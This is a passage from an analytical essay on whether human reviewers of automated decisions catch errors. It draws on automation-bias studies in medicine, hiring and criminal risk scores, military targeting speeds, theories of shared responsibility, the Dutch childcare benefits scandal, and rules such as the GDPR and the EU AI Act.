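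These caseworkers help when the model is poor but do harm when it is good, so if the vendor improves the model, the office needs caseworkers who are more careful about overturning it. The investigators of the Tempe crash pointed out that people tend to get worse at monitoring a machine as it gets more reliable, so the caseworkers may also catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. In the first example, honest families lose their income in only 20 of the 68 remaining errors, and in the other 48 the office keeps paying fraudulent claims. Without review, 50 honest families would have lost their income, so review helps honest families a great deal.

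We can account for this by multiplying each side of the condition by the harm one mistake of that kind does. In this example, review is worthwhile if wrongly stopping a payment is more than about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly continuing one, and most people would probably say it is. But at six minutes a flag, reviewing 1,000 flags takes 100 hours, which the caseworkers could instead spend investigating a smaller number of doubtful cases properly.

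### Doctors with a failing machine

Experiments can estimate how many errors reviewers catch and how many right answers they overturn. Much of this research is about medicine. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), US, European and World Health Organization bodies recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it.

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes earlier research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. They caught between half and two-thirds of the errors, close to the 60% in the example. In another study, physicians read electrocardiograms more accurately with correct advice, but on the occasions when it was wrong, they did far worse than they would have alone, an effect known as automation bias.

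A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether doctors notice that a system has stopped working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes how 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while researchers cut its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

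Neely concludes that an untested review step is just "a signature", but the figures support a more mixed conclusion. When the AI was 90% accurate, accepting all its answers would have given 90 correct classifications in every 100. The physicians got about 81, so review made the results worse. When the AI was always wrong, the physicians still got about 58 in 100 right, each of which required rejecting the AI's answer. Review was very useful here, as we would expect from the arithmetic when a machine makes many mistakes.

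Physicians could correct individual mistakes without realising that the machine was broken. They could listen to each heart, so they understood something about every case, but most did not report a failure even when asked about it. In a hospital, they would have gone on correcting some of the machine's answers and accepting others, and nobody would have switched it off.

The researchers also tried a popular remedy called cognitive forcing, which required one group to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve performance. In the final part of the trial, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. So it may not be enough for the benefits office to hide the score until a caseworker has formed an opinion. The caseworker would still lack the new evidence that phoning the family would provide.

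The trial covered one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Most real systems also fail less abruptly than the one in the trial. Neely reports that the researchers call their findings initial evidence.

Doctors also make the opposite mistake. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who frequently dismiss accurate suggestions because of their own first impressions. Critics of human review argue that if an AI consistently does better than people at a task, a reviewer adds "noise rather than signal". These mistaken rejections are the right-hand side of the condition, and an office that worries only about automation bias will overlook them.

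### Hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, and measured how well they would do a job and repay a loan. For the job measure, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the loan measure, they borrowed some experimental money, which tripled in value, and decided how much to return.

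The team then trained models to predict which applicants would do best. The "generic" models used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

In one study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some worked alone, others with a fair model or a generic one. All of them earned more if they picked someone who performed well. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

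The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when a model clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model's recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

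Yet the generic model changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared when they worked with the fair model, and they favoured men when they worked with the generic one. A small influence on each choice can add up to a large effect over thousands if it always pushes in the same direction. An employer who saw its staff override the machine almost half the time might wrongly conclude that they were protecting applicants from its bias.

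The professionals were free to disagree with the model and often did, but this did not make their decisions fair. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians, and these preferences influenced decisions about as much with a model as without one. An applicant's chances depended partly on who was reviewing, so we cannot assume here that any competent reviewer would do as well as another.

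The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employers and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, even when their own views of fairness differed. A reviewer may therefore feel free to overrule a machine but not the organisation that uses it. If a manager wants more flags approved, a caseworker's freedom to reject the score may make little difference.

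### Risk scores and race

The professionals in the European study also asked for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. An older American experiment suggests that the form of this feedback matters.

For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen recruited people online to make predictions from short profiles. In one part of the study, 1,156 people estimated how likely defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again before it. In the other, 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Each participant judged 40 real past cases.

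Green and Chen scored each prediction from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The formula is 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the person reoffended, missed court or defaulted, and 0 otherwise. Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.75.

| Who made the prediction | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the risk score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
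| People who judged first, then saw the risk score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The risk score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Without the risk score, people's predictions about defendants were no more accurate than answering 50% every time. Seeing the score made their predictions more accurate, but no more accurate than the score alone.

Judging first worked better here than in the heart-sound trial, perhaps partly because the participants were learning from a machine that worked. Even before they saw the score for a case, their estimates were better than those of people who never saw any scores. Green and Chen think earlier scores had trained them. This made them more accurate but less independent of the machine, and learning from its scores would be dangerous if the machine started to fail.

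The participants also could not tell when to trust the score. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a report of a medical trial, calls this skill "trust calibration", which means checking a recommendation more carefully when it is less likely to be accurate.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* treats knowing when to rely on the AI as a requirement for doctors and AI to work well together. Green and Chen tested five ways of presenting the machine's score in each of the two parts of their study. When the score was more accurate, people relied on it more in only one of the ten combinations, and relied on it less in three. Explaining which facts had raised or lowered the score did not make people's predictions more accurate. The participants did not understand the machine well enough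 to act as a check on it.

Feedback made participants' predictions worse. Some learned after each case whether the person had defaulted or broken the terms of release. They began to predict 0% or 100% more often, as though every outcome had been certain in advance, and did worse than those who saw only the score. An office that wants caseworkers to learn from experience should probably show them results for many similar cases together.

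The score did not use race, but people used it differently for Black and white defendants, which a court that tested only the score would have missed. When the score was higher than people's usual unaided estimate, they moved their estimates about halfway towards it for Black defendants and only 12% of the way for white defendants. Having people make their own estimate before seeing the score reduced this gap by about four-fifths.

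The participants were members of the public, so judges and loan officers might behave differently. But most of the wider research Green later reviewed supports the same conclusion.

### Reviewers who know something the machine does not

In both the European and the American experiments, the reviewers had almost the same information as the machine. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their models to facts that the professionals could also see. Green and Chen's participants saw the facts behind the score and, when the case involved a defendant, also saw the defendant's race and gender. The reviewers could not make phone calls or ask for documents in either experiment.

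This is a hard test for a reviewer, who must find patterns in the machine's data better than the machine does, with no other information. The results are a warning to the benefits office as it stands, where caseworkers see a score and a summary. They are much weaker evidence about a caseworker who reads the letter and phones the family. The professionals in the European study believed their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation, but the experiment gave them little chance to show it.

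Review seems most likely to help, then, if the machine is often wrong, the reviewer can get separate evidence, and wrongly overturning a decision does little harm. The final part of the heart-sound trial met the first condition. The benefits office could meet the other two by giving caseworkers the whole file and more time.

Green wants agencies to test reviewers before putting a system into use, and Neely suggests a test that could continue afterwards. An organisation would put known errors into reviewers' ordinary work, measure how many they catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. The benefits office would also need to investigate a sample of the real flags that caseworkers cancelled. Otherwise, a caseworker who cancelled every flag would catch all the known errors and get a perfect result.

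### Forty-five seconds a target

Armed forces now ask people to review machine recommendations much faster than the benefits office does. Schwarz and Renic quote a report that people using a US military targeting system can authorise "as many as 80 targets in an hour of work", or one every 45 seconds.

The system grew out of Project Maven. GZERO Media (2026) reports the journalist Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. According to Manson, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

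The research centre CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, and that AI could cut processes that used to take hours or days to seconds. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their operations against Iran. She does not think it is enough to say that a human always decides, and wants to know whether the people deciding had time to do so.

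The speed of review depends partly on how many people armed forces choose to assign to it. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day at 45 seconds each would take about 63 hours, or eight people working eight-hour shifts. At six minutes each, it would take 500 hours, or about 63 people. But armed forces also use such systems to save staff. CSET describes an army demonstration in which 20 people did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Most of the 2,000 were probably not there to review decisions, but any of them might have noticed a mistake.

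These figures do not show how many approved targets were wrong. Forty-five seconds may be long enough to recognise a tank in an empty desert, but far too short to find out whether a man with a rifle is a farmer. If an officer accepts 80 recommendations in a row, the machine may have been right every time, or the officer may have stopped checking. A count of approvals therefore does not show whether reviewers have enough time, which requires evidence about the particular decision.

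Air defence crews can have even less time, and both kinds of mistake can kill. In 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A crew that hesitates over a real missile may lose the people it is protecting. A caseworker can easily resolve a doubt by calling the family, but a missile crew has no equivalent. If nobody can get separate evidence in time, a person's approval adds little protection, and safety depends mainly on how people designed, tested and set up the system beforehand. This is the strongest practical support for Heller's view that people should make their judgements before the battle.

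### What counts as an error

All these calculations assume that someone knows the right answer, which can depend on what the decision is meant to achieve. In the European hiring experiment, the generic model predicted applicants' performance with 91% accuracy and the fair model with about 85%. The experiment had no separate set of applicants for a final test, so both figures may be too high. A reviewer who rejected the generic model's preference for men might choose an applicant who added up fewer numbers. That choice is an error if the employer wants only the best performer, but a correction if the employer also wants to treat women fairly.

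*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the same difficulty about European rules under which reviewers are expected to protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. It asks whether a reviewer in a hiring case would have to accept the AI provider's idea of fairness. Ideas about the right answer can also change over time. Both problems make it hard to prove that a machine biased a reviewer's decision, because nobody can be sure what an unbiased decision would have been.

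More data cannot settle how much each mistake matters. Even if an experiment showed that the benefits agency's review saves 30 honest families and lets 48 fraudulent claims continue, a claimant and a finance minister might reasonably disagree about whether this is a good trade-off.

An experiment can show whether the person who answers for each decision had a realistic chance of noticing a mistake, but not whether having such a person is worth some extra errors.

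## Does shared agency weaken responsibility?

If tests show that caseworkers have no realistic chance of noticing the fraud model's mistakes, it is unfair to blame them for missing one, and the family must find someone else to answer for it. Suchman, Barad and Amoore look for responsibility in the whole arrangement of people and machines. A critic could say that this leaves the family with no particular person to hold responsible.

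### The arrangement as an excuse

The critic argues that people are to blame only for what they themselves did. If the power to stop the family's income belonged to the whole arrangement, then the arrangement stopped it, and the vendor, the manager and the caseworker did not. An arrangement cannot feel guilty, apologise or go to prison, so the family has been wronged and nobody is to blame.

The critic can add that this suits powerful organisations. A company could hire a contractor, buy a second model and add another layer of approval, and each step would spread agency further. Large companies and governments can afford such arrangements, and the people they harm often cannot find out who is involved. If the agency told the family that the decision "emerged from a complex system", the statement might be accurate, and anyone who thinks agency belongs only to the system would have no reason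 to object.

An official inquiry can describe a system fully and still avoid judging anyone. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) discusses the commission that investigated why the US government failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its 567-page report covered the FBI, the CIA and other institutions in detail, but deliberately did not blame individuals. One of its chairmen later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. The commission had political reasons for this and was not applying a theory of shared agency, but its report still left individuals unjudged, as the critic fears.

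### Who contributed and who must answer

A defender of shared agency can reply that identifying who contributed to a harm does not settle who is responsible for it. The relative who repaid the loan also contributed to the family's loss, because the model would have had nothing to flag without those transfers, but nobody thinks the relative should answer for it. Naming more contributors therefore does not excuse any of them.

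Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, explain what the second task involves, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament or an oversight committee. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose a penalty. Setting up this relationship requires deciding who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Cooper and colleagues say that a society might hold a company's officers accountable, even if others did more to cause the harm, because the officers can explain what happened, hold a senior position or have the money to pay.

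Feminist scholars of technology have usually wanted to make the people behind a machine visible, which makes it harder for those people to avoid responsibility. An agency that says "the system decided" hides them.

The reply succeeds, but it defends the description only as a first step. Someone still has to decide who is responsible, and writers who stop at the description make it easier for an agency to leave that undecided too.

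### The problem of many hands

Governments struggled to assign responsibility for shared decisions long before they used machine learning. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson argued that both responses distort responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each person caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

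In his later work, Thompson examines the excuses that people in organisations make. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true, because organisations can replace most of their staff. But if it excuses one person, it excuses each possible replacement too, so nobody is left to blame.

People also excuse themselves by saying that they did not know. Thompson accepts this only if their ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. Senior officials are responsible if they should have known that such mistakes were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to work fast, even if they did not foresee the particular mistake. By this standard, the manager of the benefits office cannot escape blame by saying that nobody could have predicted this family's case.

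An official who says "I had no choice" usually means they did not choose which options they had. Thompson thinks we should then ask what those options were. A caseworker with 70 flags a day cannot phone 70 families, but may be able to tell the manager that six minutes per flag is too short. We can fairly blame a caseworker for never raising the problem without blaming them for the pace.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996. She described three more barriers to accountability: programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies use their terms of service to avoid liability for products they own. She compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet for a shooting, where the bullet helps cause the death but doesn't intend anything.

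The 2022 paper, which Nissenbaum also co-wrote, argues that machine learning has raised these barriers. One group may choose the data and decide what the model should predict, another may train it, and a third may monitor it in use. Developers often start from a large company's general-purpose model, which is itself the work of many hands. Machine learning also makes mistakes easier to excuse. If developers expect a skin cancer detector to be right 94% of the time, they can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they predicted.

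Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms through general-purpose models as a technical challenge that people can address. If they are right, a company that cannot say who did what may have failed to keep records. In that case, the company is accountable for its confusion and cannot use it as an excuse.

### Three reviewers and one wrong decision

Suppose the benefits office tries to protect families by having three caseworkers, Anna, Ben and Carla, review every flag. A flagged payment continues only if at least two of them object. All three approve the flag on the family, and the family loses its income.

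Lawyers and philosophers often decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened but for that act. If Anna had objected, the payment would still have stopped, because Ben and Carla would have approved and two approvals are enough. The same is true for Ben and Carla. By this "but-for" test, none of the three approvals caused the loss, even though the payment could not have stopped without at least two of them. When the office had only one caseworker, that caseworker's approval did count as a cause, so adding reviewers has given each of them an excuse that the single caseworker didn't have.

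Legal theorists have developed another test for such cases. It counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. For Anna, it works like this:

1. Given the flag and the office's rules, any two approvals are sufficient to stop the payment, because at most one person is left to object.
2. Anna and Ben both approved, so their approvals form a sufficient set.
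3. Without Anna's approval, Ben's would not be sufficient by itself.
4. Anna's approval was therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and so a cause of the loss.

The same reasoning applies to Ben and Carla, since each of them belongs to two sufficient pairs.

| Contribution | But-for cause with one reviewer? | But-for cause with three reviewers? | Necessary element of a sufficient set? |
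|---|---|---|---|
| The model's score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The manager's threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each reviewer's approval | Yes | No | Yes |

The example also shows that responsibility is not a fixed sum divided among the people involved. If Carla had objected, Anna and Ben would still have stopped the payment. Under an equal division, each of them would then bear half the responsibility, but only a third if Carla approved too. It is hard to believe that Carla's mistake would make Anna less responsible, when Anna saw the same file, knew the same facts and made the same choice in both cases. Dividing responsibility this way would also let wrongdoers reduce their blame by recruiting accomplices.

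Compensation has a fixed total. If the family lost €900 and the three reviewers had to repay it, each might owe €300, because the family should not receive €900 from each of them. This may be why people so readily talk about sharing out responsibility, but splitting the repayment does not make any reviewer less to blame.

Anna may still be less responsible than a caseworker who can stop a payment alone, because her approval had no effect without a second one. But this depends on how much her own approval could do, and it would be equally true if the second approval came from software that nobody could blame.

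Identifying the causes also does not settle who is to blame. If Anna suspected that the transfers were loan repayments and approved the flag anyway, she is more to blame than Ben and Carla, who did not suspect this. Her greater blame does not excuse them. If they are blameless, it is because of what they could see and do.

Real organisations are harder to analyse than a vote. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) discusses Braham and van Hees's account, the most influential formal account of responsibility based on this test. It supports their general approach but argues that their version is too simple to handle indirect causes. In the benefits office, the manager affects the family only through what the caseworkers do, and the vendor's engineers are even further removed, so a formal account needs to include such chains.

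### Blame for the past and a duty to change things

Sometimes nobody can trace a harm to particular acts. Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) discusses clothes made in sweatshops. In one case she cites, an American department store bought from an importer, which dealt with an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who used smaller factories, which sent some work to people's homes. The store had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. A factory owner near the bottom of such a chain may say, with some truth, that competitors would take the orders if the factory raised wages.

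Young distinguishes two models of responsibility. The "liability model" assigns responsibility for a past harm to those who caused it knowingly and voluntarily, so that they can be punished or made to pay. Her "social connection model" applies to everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process, including shoppers who have done nothing unusual. They are not usually to blame, but they share a duty to help change the process. People using this model also question conditions that most accept as normal, whereas those using the liability model usually look for a departure from them.

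In the benefits office, the liability model would apply to a manager who ignored evidence that many flags were wrong. The social connection model would also apply to officials in other departments who praised the office for its speed, and to engineers who worked on the flagging model without seeing a claim. These officials and engineers may have done nothing that deserves punishment, but they should help change how the office works.

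Young rules out using her model to excuse a manager on the grounds that everyone must now look forward and improve the system together. She says she does not aim to "replace or reject" the liability model, and she wants the law to punish factory managers who break it. But she argues that punishing them does not free the companies that sell the clothes, or the people who buy them, from responsibility. Likewise, in the voting example, Anna's guilt did not reduce Carla's.

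However, the distinction between blame and a duty to change things may be too sharp. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) objects that Young's account plays down the guilt of the American people, as a political collective, for re-electing George W. Bush during the Iraq war. It also argues that Young found a new reason for holding people responsible and mistook it for a new kind of responsibility. The objection matters for anyone who knows about a harm and can easily help to stop it. An official who receives repeated complaints from families and does nothing begins to deserve blame, even if their original connection to the model was innocent.

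### People who act together

Unlike Young's shoppers, members of an organisation often plan together. Philosophers disagree about whether the group itself can then be responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains that people who speak of collective responsibility in the strict sense do not base it on individual members' free will. On this view, a benefits agency might be to blame even if none of its staff were.

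Seumas Miller (2025), writing about autonomous weapons, argues that responsibility rests with individuals. He understands collective responsibility as joint responsibility. People act jointly when each does their part to reach a shared goal and relies on the others to do theirs. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the result.

In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts study drone video and correctly conclude that he is, the commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Miller holds all of them jointly morally responsible for killing the man. The armed forces might still make only the commander answerable under their own rules. An organisation can therefore make one person answerable while acknowledging that others took part.

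Miller also thinks organisations can close some responsibility gaps by redesigning people's jobs, because someone who accepts a new duty can be responsible for failing to carry it out. The benefits agency could make one official responsible for checking how often the model is wrong, and it would then know whom to blame if that official never checked. The official would need the staff and power to do the job, or the agency would only have created another moral crumple zone.

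Anna, Ben and Carla share the goal of deciding claims correctly. The vendor's engineers may want only to deliver software that meets its specification, and may know nothing about how the office will use it. Miller's account therefore gives less reason to hold the engineers jointly responsible for what happened to the family, though they are still responsible for their own carelessness.

Thompson rejects holding *only* organisations responsible, because that treats all members alike, whatever each of them did. He still thinks fining an organisation is often appropriate. He also thinks the damage an organisation does can be much greater than all the individual faults behind it. If responsibility is not a fixed sum, there is no reason to expect the faults to add up to the damage. In practice, though, someone still has to pay for the damage and prevent it from happening again.

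Thompson proposes appointing particular people to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. They should be independent, so that nobody can put undue pressure on them, and they should know the organisation well. These requirements conflict, because the people who know an organisation best usually have friends there. Thompson admits that he is answering the problem of many hands by adding more hands, though with more precisely defined responsibilities.

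### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents who pay for private daycare can claim costs back from the government. The tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of these parents of fraud. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, the authorities demanded repayments that sometimes reached six figures, and most of the victims came from immigrant backgrounds.

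Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model that the authorities adopted in 2013 to score the risk that an application was inaccurate. Citizenship was one factor, and applicants who were not Dutch citizens received higher scores. The model also changed as it learned from experience. When it selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them.

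The officials who used the model could not see what information had produced a parent's score. The authorities asked parents for more evidence but refused to explain what was wrong or missing. A missing signature or a late payment could lead to a demand for a large sum, payable at once. The authorities also had to show that their fraud detection was efficient by seizing enough money to cover its costs, which gave them a reason to take as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were true.

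The algorithm is not mainly to blame for the scandal. Amnesty International calls it a small but important part, alongside harsh rules and rigid interpretations of the law. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes the case of Chermaine Leysner, whom the tax authority ordered in 2012 to repay childcare allowance going back to 2008. The authorities adopted the algorithm a year after that demand, so it cannot explain her case, and blaming it would hide what people did without it.

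Many people contributed, but it is still possible to say who might deserve blame. Officials who could not see what produced a score are poor candidates for blame for the score itself. They are better candidates if they knew what was missing from a parent's file and were free to say so, but kept silent. Whoever chose citizenship as a risk factor, or required the fraud team to recover its costs, probably had other options. Leaders could not easily plead ignorance, because whistle-blowers, lawyers, journalists and the National Ombudsman had raised the alarm. The authorities had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model.

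The consequences fell mostly on institutions. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 but stayed on as a caretaker government, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next one. That same month, public prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authorities. In December, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for how they had handled data about applicants' nationality. Taxpayers fund the tax authorities, so the people who had made the decisions did not pay the fine themselves.

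The cabinet also announced a fixed amount of compensation for victims. Amnesty International objected that the scheme did not assess individual cases and offered no effective redress for discrimination. A fixed sum lets the government pay victims without first working out who caused each loss, but parents do not learn from it why the authorities suspected them.

In Bovens's terms, the cabinet answered to parliament, but many parents still had no forum where the authorities had to explain the parents' individual cases. The government accepted responsibility collectively, which was better than blaming a few officials. Yet when everyone resigns, finding out what each person did can become less urgent. On this point the excuse objection is right about real institutions, even if shared agency doesn't imply what the objection claims.

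Young's model extends responsibility to people whom an investigation into wrongdoing would leave out. Dutch politicians had treated benefit fraud as a serious problem since the 1980s and 1990s, and governments had made the penalties harsher. Voters and journalists who supported this approach did not accuse Leysner of anything, but on Young's view they share a duty to help change the policy. That work was unfinished in May 2026, when a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline on NL Times' page *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

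### Which accounts survive

The objection defeats any account that assigns agency to the arrangement *instead of* the people in it. If Jeffery is right that Amoore's view rules out accountability for both the surgeon and the robot, that part of her view fails. The objection does not undermine Amoore's advice to look for responsible people in more places, because finding that an engineer was careless does not excuse a manager who was also careless.

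Suchman's and Barad's accounts remain useful for finding out what happened and challenging misleading descriptions of it, and neither writer treats the arrangement as an excuse. But the Dutch parents also needed someone with a duty to reply to them, and neither Suchman nor Barad specifies who that should be. Miller's idea of joint responsibility helps when people worked towards a shared goal, and Young's model helps when they did not, as long as people don't use it to replace deserved blame.

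Part of the objection still holds. Even if spreading agency does not reduce anyone's responsibility, it can make responsibility much harder to prove, and an organisation that benefits from the confusion has little reason to clear it up. A better theory of agency will not change that incentive, but rules could if they specified, before any harm occurred, who must keep records, who must explain a decision and who must pay.

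## Where law and treaty talks now place responsibility

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, establishes before any harm occurs who must answer for how an organisation uses people's data. It puts most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. In the benefits office, the controller is the agency, not the caseworker who clicks "approve".

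Other recent rules on automated decisions also hold organisations responsible, but many rely on a human reviewer to make the decisions acceptable. The rules differ in how much they do to ensure that the reviewer can do the job.

### Decisions "based solely" on a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

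Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything. In guidance first adopted in 2017, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who cannot see the family's letter cannot do that, so the agency would probably not avoid Article 22 just because the caseworker clicked to approve the decision.

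In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it answered in general terms, claimed trade secrecy for the rest, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

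The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain a score it did not understand, while SCHUFA, which did understand it, would not have to. In Barad's terms, the court moved the cut between what informs a decision and who takes it, and a company that had seemed only to supply information became answerable.

The ruling does not specify how much reliance is too much. Because a high approval rate would not settle that question, the agency would need records of what the caseworkers checked.

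In February 2025 the same court ruled on an Austrian case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The family in the benefits office needs the same kind of explanation, because without one they cannot know that the letter about the loan matters.

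The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to predict or evaluate something about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

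The British test requires more than the presence of a human, but failing it has milder consequences than it used to. Organisations may now take most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A family would therefore often get human review only after losing its income, and only if it complained.

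### What the EU AI Act requires for the reviewer

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, gives separate duties to the company that builds a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the builder to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so it would probably cover the fraud score.

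Article 14 comes close to listing the assumptions behind human review and trying to make them true. The reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. But knowing about a bias does not necessarily help anyone resist it, and a caseworker with six minutes has little chance to try.

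Neither article limits caseloads. A caseworker could have good training, a clear screen and the power to cancel any flag, and still have to handle 70 flags a day. A regulator might decide that enough time is part of the support a reviewer needs, but the manager has no figure to comply with.

The Act's strictest oversight rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum work. The second check adds little if both people see the same two photographs on the same screen.

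As passed, the Act would have applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and member states backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits decisions, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's penalties fall on the builder and the user organisation, though each country decides how far to fine its own public authorities. The caseworker faces no penalty under the Act, but these two articles don't stop an agency from disciplining a caseworker for a mistake, as the Detroit police did with their detective. A family seeking compensation would have to rely on other laws. The Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it in 2025.

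### Liability without a reviewer

California took a different approach in a 2025 law, AB 316. When someone sues over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used that AI may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies whether or not anyone reviewed the decision, so it relies on none of the five assumptions.

AB 316 prevents the vendor and the agency from blaming the machine, but it does not make anyone automatically liable. The vendor can still argue that its model did not cause the loss, that it could not have foreseen the loss, or that someone else was at fault. Both the vendor and the agency could use that last argument to blame the caseworker.

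A proposed American bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place responsibility on developers more directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, describes it as making developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The bill is still a discussion draft and targets the most advanced AI, so it would probably not affect the maker of a small fraud model. Its approach suits cases in which a model does something that neither its user nor a reviewer could have expected. It would help less with the benefits office, where the model does what its builders intended and the manager's choices turn its mistakes into lost income.

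### The American rule for weapons

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and need not involve manual control.

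The directive does more to ensure that operators understand a weapon than to give them time to decide. It calls for realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Whoever authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the laws of war. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. This review is close to Cummings's idea of certifying a weapon before the battle, and it carries the same risk that an error missed beforehand will be repeated in every attack.

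### Three years of talks in Geneva

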